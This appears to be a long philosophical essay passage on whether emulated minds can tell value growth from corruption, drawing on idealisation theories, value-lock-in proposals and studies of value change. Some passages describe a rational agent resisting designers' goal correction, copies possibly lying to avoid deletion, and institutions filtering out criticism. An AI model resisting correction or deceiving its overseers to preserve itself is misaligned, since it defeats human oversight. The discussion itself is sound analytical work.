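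The realist can therefore maintain that growth is possible, but feeling "more myself" is still not good evidence of it. If a judge has sound values, her sense that a change revealed someone's true self may be a reliable sign that the change was good, but she could have simply asked whether it was good. The same feeling will mislead her if her values are unsound. These experiments were not designed to test whether there are moral truths to track.

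### An emulation reviews its own edits

The assessor might review her edit and report that her calm self had been there all along, underneath the guilt. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) argue that feeling authentic can matter to people's well-being even if no true self exists, because people use the feeling as a cue that they are living up to a shared idea of a good life. If so, the assessor's feeling is evidence only that she meets her current standards.

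She is also likely to judge herself more generously than she would someone else. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate how morally good the true self is from 0 to 100, and participants gave the average person 71.8 and themselves 82.8. Strohminger and colleagues had earlier found that people seemed to flatter everyone's true self equally, but the newer result suggests that they flatter their own a little more.

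People also often treat improvements as discoveries, as if the person had hardly changed. An emulation trying to limit its drift might therefore undercount the edits it liked. After lowering her guilt in twenty steps, the assessor could sincerely say that she had changed very little, because each step had felt like uncovering who she was. She would do better to measure how much her file had changed than to rely on her impression.

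Her edit could affect her judgement more directly. If losing guilt made her more like people who score higher on psychopathy, she might give less weight to moral traits when deciding whether she was still the same person. She would remember her childhood and recognise her friends, and might conclude that nothing important had changed. The research compared people who already differed in psychopathy, so it doesn't show that an edit would have this effect. Still, anyone planning to edit guilt would have reason to test for it on a copy first.

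### Reviewers who start from the same values

Outside reviewers would avoid some of these problems because they have not undergone the edit. But if they share the emulation's starting values, they are likely to share her blind spots. A thousand unedited copies of her might all reject her new outlook, and their agreement would be little more informative than one copy's opinion. If her original values were good, the copies might be good at spotting corruption. They would be worse at recognising growth beyond those values, because it might look to them like a loss of identity.

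The results on politics suggest that a panel should include both liberals and conservatives. An all-liberal panel would tend to see a conversion to liberal views as the stranger becoming himself, and its members would have little reason to question that. If conservatives were included, the disagreement would at least show how much the verdict depended on who was judging, though not which side was right.

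The edited mind's own attitude may influence outsiders too. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's follow-up paper, Jennifer Rowe suggests that people might be more willing to see Gage as the same person if he consciously embraced his new character. If she is right, an edit that also made the emulation approve of the change could make the change look better to reviewers as well as to the customer. Reviewers could guard against this by examining what the emulation does before hearing how it feels about the change.

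### Judging a change without knowing its direction

Reviewers could also judge a change without knowing which version came first. Suppose they received a kind Phineas and a cruel Phineas in random order and had to decide whether the two were the same person. They wouldn't know whether he had improved or deteriorated, so they couldn't treat the two cases differently. This would remove the effect Tobia found and stop them from favouring a version just because it was the original. They would still prefer the Phineas whose values they shared, though, and details in the files might reveal the order.

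Hiding the values themselves would remove more of the bias. Reviewers might learn only that an emulation had deleted one motive after years of wanting to, with full information and no pressure. They could then assess the process without being swayed by the result. But they couldn't tell whether a foreman had deleted his pity or his cruelty, which is what matters most to his workers.

No experiment seems to have tested whether either kind of blinding makes people better at judging personal change, but science offers a partial model. Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025) approved the plan for Lee and Feldman's replication before any data existed, so the researchers could not choose their methods to suit the results. Before an edit, an emulation could likewise list what would count as damage and leave the list with someone else.

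The assessor could combine this with a blind audit. An edited and an unedited copy of her would each decide the same two hundred claims. Reviewers would then mark the unfair refusals in the shuffled decisions without knowing which copy had made them. Some reviewers should be strict about claims and others lenient. If both groups found more unfair refusals by the edited copy, it would be hard to dismiss the result as a matter of taste. If only the lenient reviewers did, the audit would show that the disagreement is about how much benefit of the doubt a stranger deserves.

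## Could an ideal version of the mind judge its changes?

When strict and lenient reviewers disagree about the claims assessor's refusals, neither group has much authority over her, but a better version of herself might have more. Suppose she knew what became of everyone whose claim she refused, had thought about it for as long as she liked, and was neither tired nor afraid of losing her job. The values she would have then are her idealised values. On one popular view, these determine what she ought to value now. If so, an edit is growth when it brings her values closer to them and corruption when it takes her values further away.

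People already reason like this when they ask what they would think if they weren't so angry, or if they understood a situation better. By this test, people can be wrong by their own standards. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He would lose the desire if he knew, so someone could show him his mistake without telling him what to value.

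### Two meanings of corruption

Philosophers disagree about why an ideal self's opinion should count. According to moral realism, some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, growth means getting closer to the truth about them, and corruption means moving away from it or becoming less able to find it. An ideal self's opinion counts because it is reliable evidence of that truth, but it doesn't make anything good or bad.

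Idealising subjectivism holds that something is valuable for a person because her ideal self would value it, and denies that there is an independent truth about what is valuable. On this view, corruption can only mean moving away from what she would value on reflection.

The two views can disagree about the foreman who deleted his pity. A realist can say he became worse even if he would have made the same edit with perfect knowledge. A subjectivist first has to work out what the foreman would want with perfect knowledge. He might be ashamed of himself, but if he would still despise pity, the edit brought him closer to his idealised values, and the subjectivist has to count it as growth for him. She could still condemn it by her own values and help his workers stop him.

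Realism supports the answer most people want about the foreman, but it doesn't give a mind a way to check whether it has found the truth. The foreman may sincerely report that he has discovered that pity is a mistake, and a realist who thinks he is wrong still needs a way to show it.

Subjectivists have trouble explaining why they idealise at all, an objection David Enoch makes in a passage quoted in gwern's *Against utilitarianism*. People keep a watch charged because they want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm, because any reading would be correct. Similarly, a realist has an obvious reason to prefer the judgement of a calm, well-informed assessor. If her judgement creates the standard, it is harder to say why she needs to be calm and well informed. The example of the man with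 the petrol gives part of an answer, since information helps people get what they already want, but it doesn't explain why information would help the assessor decide what to want.

### Fred, the diamond and Steve

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want, and he began by describing how one might idealise a single person. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B. More generally, a person's extrapolated volition is what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were.

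In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Looking inside Fred's mind would show that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and this wish would strengthen over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would find Fred's regret over the murder as easy to predict as his regret over choosing the wrong box.

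Emulations might modify themselves routinely, so we can try the method on the assessor. Once she feels less guilt, she rejects her old worries, much as Fred would reject his plan. But Fred already believed that hatred was a bad reason to kill, whereas she never believed that guilt was a bad reason to reopen a file. She only wanted to work faster. So the fact that she is glad afterward doesn't show that the edit was part of her volition.

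The foreman is more like Fred, because he had long wished to be rid of his pity, just as Fred wished to be rid of his hatred. Yudkowsky hopes that people wish to be kinder than they are, and he uses "humane" for what humans would like to become. Fred wishes to be kinder, but the foreman doesn't. It is also unclear why a wish about a desire should overrule the desire itself, since the foreman's pity was one of his attitudes, just as his contempt for it is.

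Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when he won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would not understand the result.

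Yudkowsky would also let distant selves forbid things more easily than demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. An emulation could adopt a similar rule, refusing any edit that would horrify its distant selves but requiring much more than their enthusiasm to make one. The rule is cautious, but it too assumes that the distant selves are sound. The foreman's distant selves might be horrified by an edit that restored his pity.

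### Knowing everything

Giving a mind full information may be the least arbitrary way to idealise it, because a mind that knew every relevant fact couldn't later discover that it had overlooked one.

But a mind that knew everything would be very different from the assessor. Imagine a version of her with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with tiny flowing mirrors that compute something she has no concept for. When she asks whether the mirrors' computation is conscious, the being replies that the closest short answer is no. She would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the being warns her that this would be a terrible mistake. Perhaps she should defer to it, since it started out as her and knows far more than she does. But we could also imagine giving a dog full information, and few owners would ask that super-intelligent former dog whether to have their pet put down.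 The being and the former dog are both at a very long distance on Yudkowsky's scale.

Full information might not settle the assessor's question anyway. Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to David Hume hold that people can work out from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. She could learn which claims were honest and what happened to every claimant, and still have to decide how many dishonest claims it is worth paying to avoid refusing one honest one. If she can't decide this from the facts she has now, it isn't obvious that she could decide it with the rest of them.

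### The bliss machine

Full information also seems to include knowing what experiences are like, and some experiences change the person who has them. Suppose a machine produces pleasure so intense that anyone who spends time in it comes to regard that pleasure as the highest good. It works by sending the brain reward signals that are stronger than those produced by travel, good food or falling in love, but of the same kind. An emulation that now cares more about friendship and knowledge than about pleasure learns that the machine would have the same effect on it.

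If the emulation's ideal self enters the machine, its idealised values will put machine pleasure above everything else. If it stays out, it will be ignorant of what may be the best experience available. The emulation can't tell just by predicting the conversion whether it would be an insight or an addiction, and the same problem arises with the novel that turns its readers into egoists.

One reply is that an ideal self could study the machine from outside, learning which signals it sends, what users say about it, and what they give up to return. People judge heroin this way. They know addicts crave it intensely, but they don't see this as a reason to start. *Against utilitarianism* describes a doctoral thesis by Anton Tupa that defends a similar view. Tupa doubts that people learn much about an experience's value from knowing what it is like, so he thinks an ideal judge could assess a life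 without taking the point of view of the person living it.

That would keep the emulation out of the machine, but might also keep it from learning to love music. Someone who had never cared for music could study concertgoers' brains for years without understanding why they go. A mind can't grow through new experiences if experience never counts as information about value, but if it always counts, then the machine's appeal to those who have tried it is evidence that it is valuable. Anyone who says that concerts teach people something while the machine merely hooks them has already judged what is valuable, so full information alone can't supply that judgement.

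A moral realist can at least say there is a fact about whether machine pleasure is the highest good. But the machine would convert everyone whether or not that were true, so the number of converts is no evidence either way.

### Too many voices

The order of a mind's experiences may also affect its values. A man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and invests in cryptocurrency, so he moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had joined a monastery the year before, the same woman might have had much less effect on him. Even if an ideal self eventually read every book and met everyone, it might reach different values depending on which books and people it encountered first.

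In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that basing a person's good on what she would want with full information is unworkable. One of his objections is that there are "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over her life, so idealising her at thirty may produce a different adviser from idealising her at sixty. If the advisers disagree, it seems arbitrary to listen to only one, and combining their advice requires deciding how much each should count.

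Sobel also thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make someone unable to judge another fairly. A judge who lived as a monk and then as a gambler would experience gambling as a former monk. Sobel considers letting her forget each life before starting the next, then restoring all her memories at the end. But remembering gambling as someone who has also been a monk may be very different from having been a gambler, and the process might drive her mad. If it didn't, she might find ordinary life so poor by comparison that she would think her original self better off dead.

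gwern replies that these objections work only if the ideal judge must never make a mistake. If she may sometimes be wrong, she can be useful without having lived every life. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis the same summary discusses, would compare lives in pairs and accept a rough ranking, just as people can rank flavours of ice cream without being very precise about it. Exactness may also be too much to ask. Some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. Likewise, a person's ideal selves might disagree about her career and still all agree that she shouldn't spend her life torturing cats.

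This reply works well when the disagreements are small. But someone who values her friends, stimulating work and the environment might, with full information, become either a marine biologist or an eco-terrorist. The biologist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would despise the biologist's comfortable life. Both might be well informed and consistent.

Nick Bostrom has suggested a parliament for conflicts of this sort. For one person, the members would be many extrapolated versions of her, who would vote and trade with one another. The terrorist would probably lose. Someone would still have to choose the voting rule, and the same preferences can produce different winners under different rules. If each member votes only for a favourite, the winner may even be an option that would lose to every other in a two-way contest. Someone would also have to choose the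 members, and if most of them had been in the bliss machine, a majority would vote for it.

Another way to choose is to listen to whichever ideal self most resembles the person as she is now. Its advice would be easier to understand and feel less alien. But the reason for idealising was that her present values might be mistaken, so resembling her now is no reason to trust an ideal self. The ideal self most like the foreman, for example, is probably cruel.

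### Letting the mind choose its own ideal

A subjectivist might ask the mind how it wants to be idealised. If an emulation trusts quiet reflection and distrusts anything that floods it with pleasure, its ideal self stays out of the pleasure machine. But a person can be divided about how to think as well as about what to value. The assessor may trust herself most when she is calm, but also suspect that she understands claimants' distress best when she is upset. If she calmly considers which state to trust, she is already favouring calm judgement.

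A mind's views about how to think can also be bad. Someone may trust only his guru, or want to fix his opinions now so that he never has to learn anything upsetting. Arguing that he wouldn't want this if he were better informed is circular, because it uses his idealised views to decide how to idealise him. It is like asking a club to choose its voting system by a vote held under the best system.

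We could at least require that the resulting mind approve of the method that produced it, but almost any method would pass this test, because the method itself could instill that approval. For example, a mind brainwashed to care only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

More checking doesn't solve the problem either. Even if ten copies of the assessor thought for a thousand years while ten more checked each step, a hundred copies might notice a mistake the others had missed, and the copies might change their minds in the next thousand years. If the final answer is supposed to *define* what is valuable for her, she needs a reason to stop at one point rather than another.

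Some anti-realists conclude that no ideal self has the final say. A person can treat her possible selves as advisers, but she has to choose which of them to listen to, and this choice helps make her who she is. If a man learned that his ideal self would resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, he could refuse to follow that self. This freedom is reassuring when the ideal self is a monster, but it would also let the foreman reject an ideal self who was ashamed of him, so his idealised values would count against his edit only if he chose to let them.

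### Trusting the next step

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to precisely define a goal for AI by describing a process for working out what to value, instead of listing values. He didn't think this was an adequate way to control AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

Christiano later defended a more modest use of idealisation. He agrees that an ideal self's approval doesn't work well as a definition of what is good, but he thinks it is a useful guide for people who are badly placed to work out what is good directly. People fending off a catastrophe, for example, could hand the question to a version of themselves that was no longer in that position. This version would only need to be more trustworthy than they are now, not perfect, and it could then choose the next improvement. He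 hopes that improving in small steps, with each version approving the next, can avoid the danger that almost any process will approve of itself.

The assessor, who chose her edit while tired and afraid for her job, could use this advice. A sensible first step would be to guarantee her job for a year and let her rest, and only then ask whether she still wanted the edit. This would improve the conditions in which she judges the disputed value without changing the value itself, unlike the earlier series of steps that took her guilt from 100 to 0 with each version approving of the next.

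Christiano thinks small steps soon become less useful. They work best while a person's situation has obvious faults to fix. After that, she has to decide which further changes would make her a better judge, and eventually answer the original questions about value.

He also admits that even the simplest steps involve value judgements. People have conflicting desires, and an improvement may strengthen some at the expense of others. The first step, a month's rest, would help the assessor think more clearly, but it might also make the widow's distress seem less urgent. Most people would still let the assessor rest, but they would be relying on their own view of which state is better for judging claims.

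### Crash space

Small steps can still take a mind a long way from the brain it started with. In *Crash Space*, a short story with an afterword, R. Scott Bakker (2015) argues that human judgement may stop working when that happens. People understand themselves and one another without knowing how brains work, by using quick rules that respond to cues, such as taking a friend's wince as a sign that a remark hurt him. These rules are reliable only while the cues stay connected to what people think and feel. Bakker uses the term "crash space" for a situation in which familiar ways of solving problems seem to apply but no longer work.

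He thinks changing the brain is riskier than changing its surroundings. A new environment makes some old instincts misfire, which is how he explains irrational fears, but changing the brain alters its relation to every environment at once. He suggests that even letting everyone erase painful memories, which seems harmless, could prove disastrous. *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* (2015) reproduces comments in which he calls a version of this problem the Augmentation Paradox and considers it about as serious as any problem could be for transhumanism, the movement to enhance people with technology.

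In the story, people have almost complete control over their emotions. Guilt restrains people partly because they can't switch it off. Once the assessor can, her guilt lasts only as long as she lets it. Turning it down a little also weakens her reluctance to turn it down further. She could also raise her guilt and then feel too guilty to lower it.

If Bakker is right, idealisation becomes less trustworthy the further it goes. Human judgement evolved to deal with minds like a better-rested assessor's, but not with the galaxy-sized one, so neither her confidence in her own values nor the assessor's impression of her would be very reliable.

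But Bakker offers an argument rather than evidence, and he seems too sure that every enhancement will be disruptive. The Parkinson's patient regained his insight when his doctors adjusted his stimulator, so altering a brain can also repair its judgement. A commenter on Bakker's afterword adds that people have always adapted their ways of thinking to new conditions. Bakker replies that the tools people use to adapt are the ones that will fail. His argument is more persuasive about large, rapid changes that many people make at once, because nobody would still have the old connections between cues and minds that they would need to notice what had gone wrong.

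### Two hundred lives

A biological person can only imagine an ideal self, but an emulation could build rough versions of one and test whether the order of its experiences matters.

Suppose the assessor lists ten year-long experiences that might change how she sees her work, including living as someone whose claim was refused, investigating fraud, studying philosophy and using the bliss machine. Ten experiences can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, too many to try. But she could make two hundred copies of herself from before the edit and give each a random order. At a thousand times human speed, each copy would finish its ten years in less than four days. She could then ask them all how much benefit of the doubt a stranger deserves, and whether she should lower her guilt.

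If all two hundred gave the same answers, she could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of the possible orders would give different ones. Her idealised values, as far as these ten experiences could reveal them, would not depend on what she happened to do first. This would partly answer the worry about order, which philosophers can otherwise only speculate about.

Agreement would not show that the copies were right, because something else might have caused it. If the bliss machine converts everyone, all two hundred will agree that nothing matters as much as getting back into it. The assessor could repeat the trial without the machine. If the copies no longer agreed, she would know that the machine had caused the agreement, but not whether it had done so because the copies learned something from it.

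The copies also share her original values and any faults in the emulation. Two hundred copies of the foreman might all go on despising pity. For a subjectivist, that would be strong evidence about the foreman's idealised values, and so about what counts as growth for him. A realist would want to know whether copies of very different people came to share the same values. If copies of the foreman, a nurse and a monk all came to value pity, their starting points would be less likely to explain the agreement, and the realist could take it as some evidence that they had all found a truth. But they would all have human brains, and the same person might have chosen their experiences, so a shared bias could still explain it.

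The assessor could also learn from disagreement. If 120 copies became more generous to claimants and 80 became stricter, she could look for what divided them. Perhaps those that investigated fraud before living with a refused claim came to see every claimant as a suspect. A realist would say at least one group was mistaken, while a subjectivist might have to accept that the assessor's idealised values don't settle how generous to be. Either could still use whatever the copies agreed on. If both groups thought she shouldn't change her guilt, she would have a good reason to leave it alone without first deciding which group was wiser.

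The trial would be morally troubling if emulations are conscious, because the assessor would be creating two hundred people who would live two thousand years between them and might not want her to delete them afterwards. They might also say whatever would prolong the trial. She could read their conclusions only if they passed a lie detector test in which they said that nothing had taken over their minds. That might catch a copy that was lying to stay alive. But a copy that had fallen in love with the bliss machine would pass, because it would sincerely believe that it had found the most important thing there is.

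## Is it worse to freeze an emulation's values or to let them wander?

An emulation that can't fully trust its own approval, its feeling of being itself or the advice of its ideal self might decide to stop its values from changing at all. Refusing edits wouldn't be enough, because ordinary experience changes values too. The claims assessor could never edit her guilt and still become callous after forty years of reading fraudulent claims. To freeze her values completely, she would also have to undo what experience did to them, and the simplest way is to go back to an earlier copy.

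### Copies that consent to deletion

Shulman described how a large group of emulations could keep its values from changing. Testers would thoroughly examine one saved copy, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. Whenever there was work, the group would run a fresh copy of it. That copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before its experiences could change its values, and another would take over. Shulman called such a group a superorganism because its members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, as ants do for a colony.

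He thought some people would agree to this. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard a reset as no worse than forgetting a night out. But the person in the survey question keeps all her memories, whereas nobody will remember a deleted copy's last day. Other people might see deletion as death and accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

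The method preserves whatever values the saved copy has. Shulman pointed out that unchanging copies could staff a police force that upheld a liberal constitution, or one that upheld "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that such a group would innovate much less. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge back into one mind, so keeping a single version means losing much of what the copies learned. The version with the best average performance might also be worse at every task than a specialist. Hanson added that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to be loyal to their teams, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thought emulations could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property rights, contracts and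 trade, which don't require shared values.

These objections concern how well frozen emulations would work, not whether freezing is possible. But freezing could make them much less effective. If the assessor restarted from the same copy every morning, she would never learn that a certain garage inflates its repair bills. She could leave notes for the next day's copy, but notes can change values too. After reading forty years of warnings about dishonest claimants, a fresh copy might within hours become as callous as one that had dealt with those claimants itself.

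### Preserving values for a million years

According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible for an institution to preserve detailed values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One way would be to store whole emulated people and consult them on each new decision.

Storing the file is the easy part. If an institution kept five copies of every digit, and each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of having flipped, the majority would be wrong for only about one digit in 100,000. The institution could repair damaged copies before more errors built up, and it could keep the copies in different places so that a single fire or earthquake wouldn't destroy them all.

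Error correction can preserve a stored emulation, but a running emulation learns and changes even when the computer runs it exactly as written. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes waking a fresh copy for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. It could also have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones.

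The institution would still have to distinguish drift from a sensible response to new information. One proposed sign of drift is that the original hears a fair summary of the experienced copy's view and feels sure that the copy has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. This test would catch some corruption, but it would also flag growth that the original couldn't yet appreciate. Another sign is that copies reach different verdicts because they heard the same arguments in a different order. This test is less biased towards the original, but it can't detect a change that every order produces, such as conversion by the bliss machine.

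Some minds would protect their goals without any institution. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied idealised agents that can rewrite their utility function, the formula they use to score outcomes. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it swap its goal for one that gives it a perfect score whatever happens. The agent would use the bug if it judged the future by the goal it would have then, but would refuse if it foresaw the effects and judged them by its current goal, because its future self would no longer try to win. An agent that refused for this reason would also resist its designers if they had given it the wrong goal and wanted to correct it.

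A human emulation does not have to reason this way, because its current values may include a wish to have better ones. Someone who vaguely senses that strangers deserve more patience already has a reason to let herself change. The foreman who deleted his pity has no such wish, so he would have strong reason to lock his values in place.

### Can values stay fixed while the rest of the mind learns?

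Freezing would sacrifice much less if the assessor could lock her values and still learn about the garage. This might be possible for an artificial mind whose designers kept its goals in a separate formula. But *AGI and Lock-in* notes that human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought spread through the mind.

The blogger tsvibt argues in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) that human values are "diasystemic", meaning that each one runs through many parts of the mind instead of being separate. Friendship, for example, includes noticing a friend in the street sooner than an acquaintance, and skills and habits that work better when he is there. If someone deleted all this supposedly neutral knowledge and left only the warm feeling at the sight of him, the feeling might soon fade, because nothing else in the mind would lead back to the friendship.

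The assessor's concern for claimants may be similar. It could include noticing that a signature is shaky and remembering how confusing the forms were when her own father died. As she gains experience, she might start to see a shaky signature as a sign of forgery. Nobody would have edited her guilt, but she would give claimants less benefit of the doubt. To prevent this, she would have to freeze much of her perception and memory too, and then she could hardly learn her trade.

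This argument rests on examples, and tsvibt is confident only that it describes human minds as they are now. A better organised mind might keep its values more separate. Some evidence also suggests that parts of a human mind can change separately. Most of the OCD patients who behaved differently under brain stimulation reported no change in their moral outlook. The assessor might therefore be able to protect some of her values for a while, even if she couldn't isolate them completely.

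A value that never changed could still fail in a new situation. Suppose the assessor froze her conviction that every claimant deserves a separate hearing at a time when only biological people made claims. Later, a thousand copies of one emulation each claim for the same damaged computer. Her conviction doesn't settle whether they are one claimant or a thousand, so she can't answer without adding to the value she meant to freeze.

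A frozen value can also lose its influence without changing. tsvibt imagines a parliament that has rules for handling any issue but can't understand a powerful new technology. People who do understand the technology gradually take power from the parliament, although nobody has repealed its rules. Similarly, the assessor might keep her old concern for claimants while deciding more and more of her cases out of newer habits.

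### Protected errors and unwilling copies

Freezing an emulation's values preserves the mistaken ones along with the good ones. If someone had frozen the values of a kindly Bristol merchant in 1750, he might still be generous to his neighbours and untroubled by the slave trade. This can happen without bad intentions, since the merchant might have frozen his values because he wanted to remain a decent man.

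An institution that wants to keep its values from drifting might also have to protect its errors from criticism. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how it could build simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and avoid all further exposure to them. Even incoherent values could survive if the institution prevented anyone from thinking them through. An emulation could install a similar filter in itself, but it would never find out what it had missed. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it possible that careful reflection leads most minds to similar conclusions. If so, only minds that refused to reflect would keep very different values.

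Resets may also wrong the emulation. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests whether she puts human interests first, and when she doesn't, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It also often resets her to earlier, more productive states. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a holiday. The company also makes her averse to thinking about her own values and limits her ability to change them.

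Bradley and Saad argue that this treatment plausibly involves wrongful destruction, brainwashing and stunting, among other wrongs. They designed the story to illustrate many kinds of mistreatment and don't present it as typical. Still, it shows how a company could cite safety or productivity to justify each reset while doing little to benefit the emulation.

Unlike Emma, Shulman's copies agree to deletion. Their consent makes the arrangement more defensible, but the saved copy gives it before the work begins. By evening, a copy may have made a friend, or become interested in a difficult claim and want to see how it ends. She might reasonably withdraw her consent. If the group lets her go, it has failed to freeze its values. If it deletes her anyway, it overrides her because her values have changed, which is when her consent matters most. The group could store her instead, but someone would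 have to decide whether she would ever run again.

### How well people foresee their own change

A mind that lets its values wander will want to know how far they are likely to go, and people may be poor at predicting this. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as success, security and pleasure. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to answer in ten years. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so they compared what thirty-year-olds expected with what forty-year-olds remembered, for example.

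At every age, people expected less change than the older group reported. The gap was smaller among older participants but remained in those over 50. The researchers called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had already become who they would always be.

In *The "end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), Jarrett objected that Quoidbach and colleagues hadn't followed the same people over time, so participants might have exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. The researchers had tried to check this for personality against a separate study that measured 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, the separate study found 0.52, while participants' memories implied 0.51 and their predictions implied 0.65. This suggests that the error was in the predictions, although the two studies used different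 questionnaires. The researchers made no such check for values.

Jarrett also pointed out that someone can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 4 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 2 or 6 in ten years. Her best single guess is still 4, so she appears to expect no change. To address this, the researchers asked another group how much they had changed or would change as people, and again found that people predicted less change than older people reported. That answers much of the objection for change in general, but not for values.

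A later dispute concerned 2,390 Americans, with an average age of 55, whom researchers did follow over time. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) concluded that most of them predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, because they thought Harris and Busseri had paid too much attention to average trends. If half the participants became happier and the other half became less happy by the same amount, the average would not move, even though everyone had changed. Harris and Busseri defended their finding in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020). Neither side measured values, so the dispute mainly shows how much the answer depends on what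 researchers count as change.

Expecting little change may sometimes be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022), young adults said they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but didn't expect to become more so, which roughly matches how those traits usually develop. But Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) found in *Personality traits are less stable than people think* that 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else they were asked about. Data on 166,971 people showed that it changed about as much as things like self-esteem and life satisfaction. An emulation should probably expect its values to change more than it feels they will, but it can't determine how much more from these studies.

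### What happens to adults' values

Studies that follow people over many years give a better idea of how values change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed data on 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and sympathisers, followed for 18 years, and on a representative sample of 19,566 Germans, covering 26 years. In both groups, values kept changing until about age 40. People came to care more about helping others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power.

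*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) studied 10,860 people over 11 years. Their values also changed, especially when they were younger, and they gave increasing priority to universalism, which covers ideals such as peace and equality. But an earlier study summarised in the paper found that New Zealanders' concern for others fell slightly over three years. The direction of change may therefore depend on the country, the period or how researchers measure values.

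Some apparent change in values is noise. When people answered a values questionnaire twice, six weeks apart, the correlation between their answers averaged 0.75, where 1 would mean nobody's position had shifted relative to anyone else's. Over one to two years, it averaged 0.56. Few people's values can have changed much in six weeks, so part of the difference between their two sets of answers over that period probably comes from the questionnaire.

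These studies are somewhat reassuring, since most people don't become unrecognisable between 30 and 50, but they cover only decades of ordinary human life. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists possible causes of change in adults, including wars, economic crises, physical decline, marriage and retirement. An emulation might avoid physical decline, but it could also edit itself. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through the 18 years of the German activist study in less than a week. Nobody knows whether its values would settle down, as people's tend to, or keep changing for thousands of years.

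### Random steps and steady pressure

How far an emulation's values wander depends on whether something keeps pushing them in one direction. Suppose each small experience moves a value up or down by one unit. If the direction is random each time, most of the moves cancel out, and after 10,000 experiences the value will typically be about 100 units from where it started (the square root of the number of moves). If every move is in the same direction, it will be 10,000 units away.

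Even a slight bias in one direction matters. If 51 per cent of 10,000 steps go up and 49 per cent go down, the value ends up 200 units higher on average, which is twice the typical distance for unbiased random steps. An emulation that took one step every subjective hour, at a thousand times human speed, would complete all 10,000 in ten hours.

Whether values drift at random or are pushed in one direction affects which safeguards work. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests removing random drift by taking a majority vote among many systems with slightly different histories. Averaging has a similar effect. If 100 copies of the assessor drifted independently and at random, the average of their values would typically be only 10 units from the start. But if all of them were subject to the same slight push, the average would still be about 200 units away, and the copies' agreement might make the change look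 like a discovery.

A steady push isn't necessarily bad. The Germans moved fairly consistently towards caring more about others, and many people would call that growing up. But an emulation whose employer rewards it for being content would also change in a consistent direction. It couldn't tell which kind of change it had undergone from how far its values had moved, so it would have to find out what was pushing them.

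### When competition chooses the values

Values can disappear from a population even if nobody's values change. Nick Bostrom argues that unrestrained competition among emulations could remove much of what people care about, including happiness, humour and conscious experience. Shulman explains how this might happen. Because emulations are cheap to copy, employers and emulations would keep making copies until wages barely covered the cost of the hardware. A line of emulations with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computing power. If an alteration raised productivity but risked insanity or a change of values, competition could force emulations to adopt it just to earn enough to keep running.

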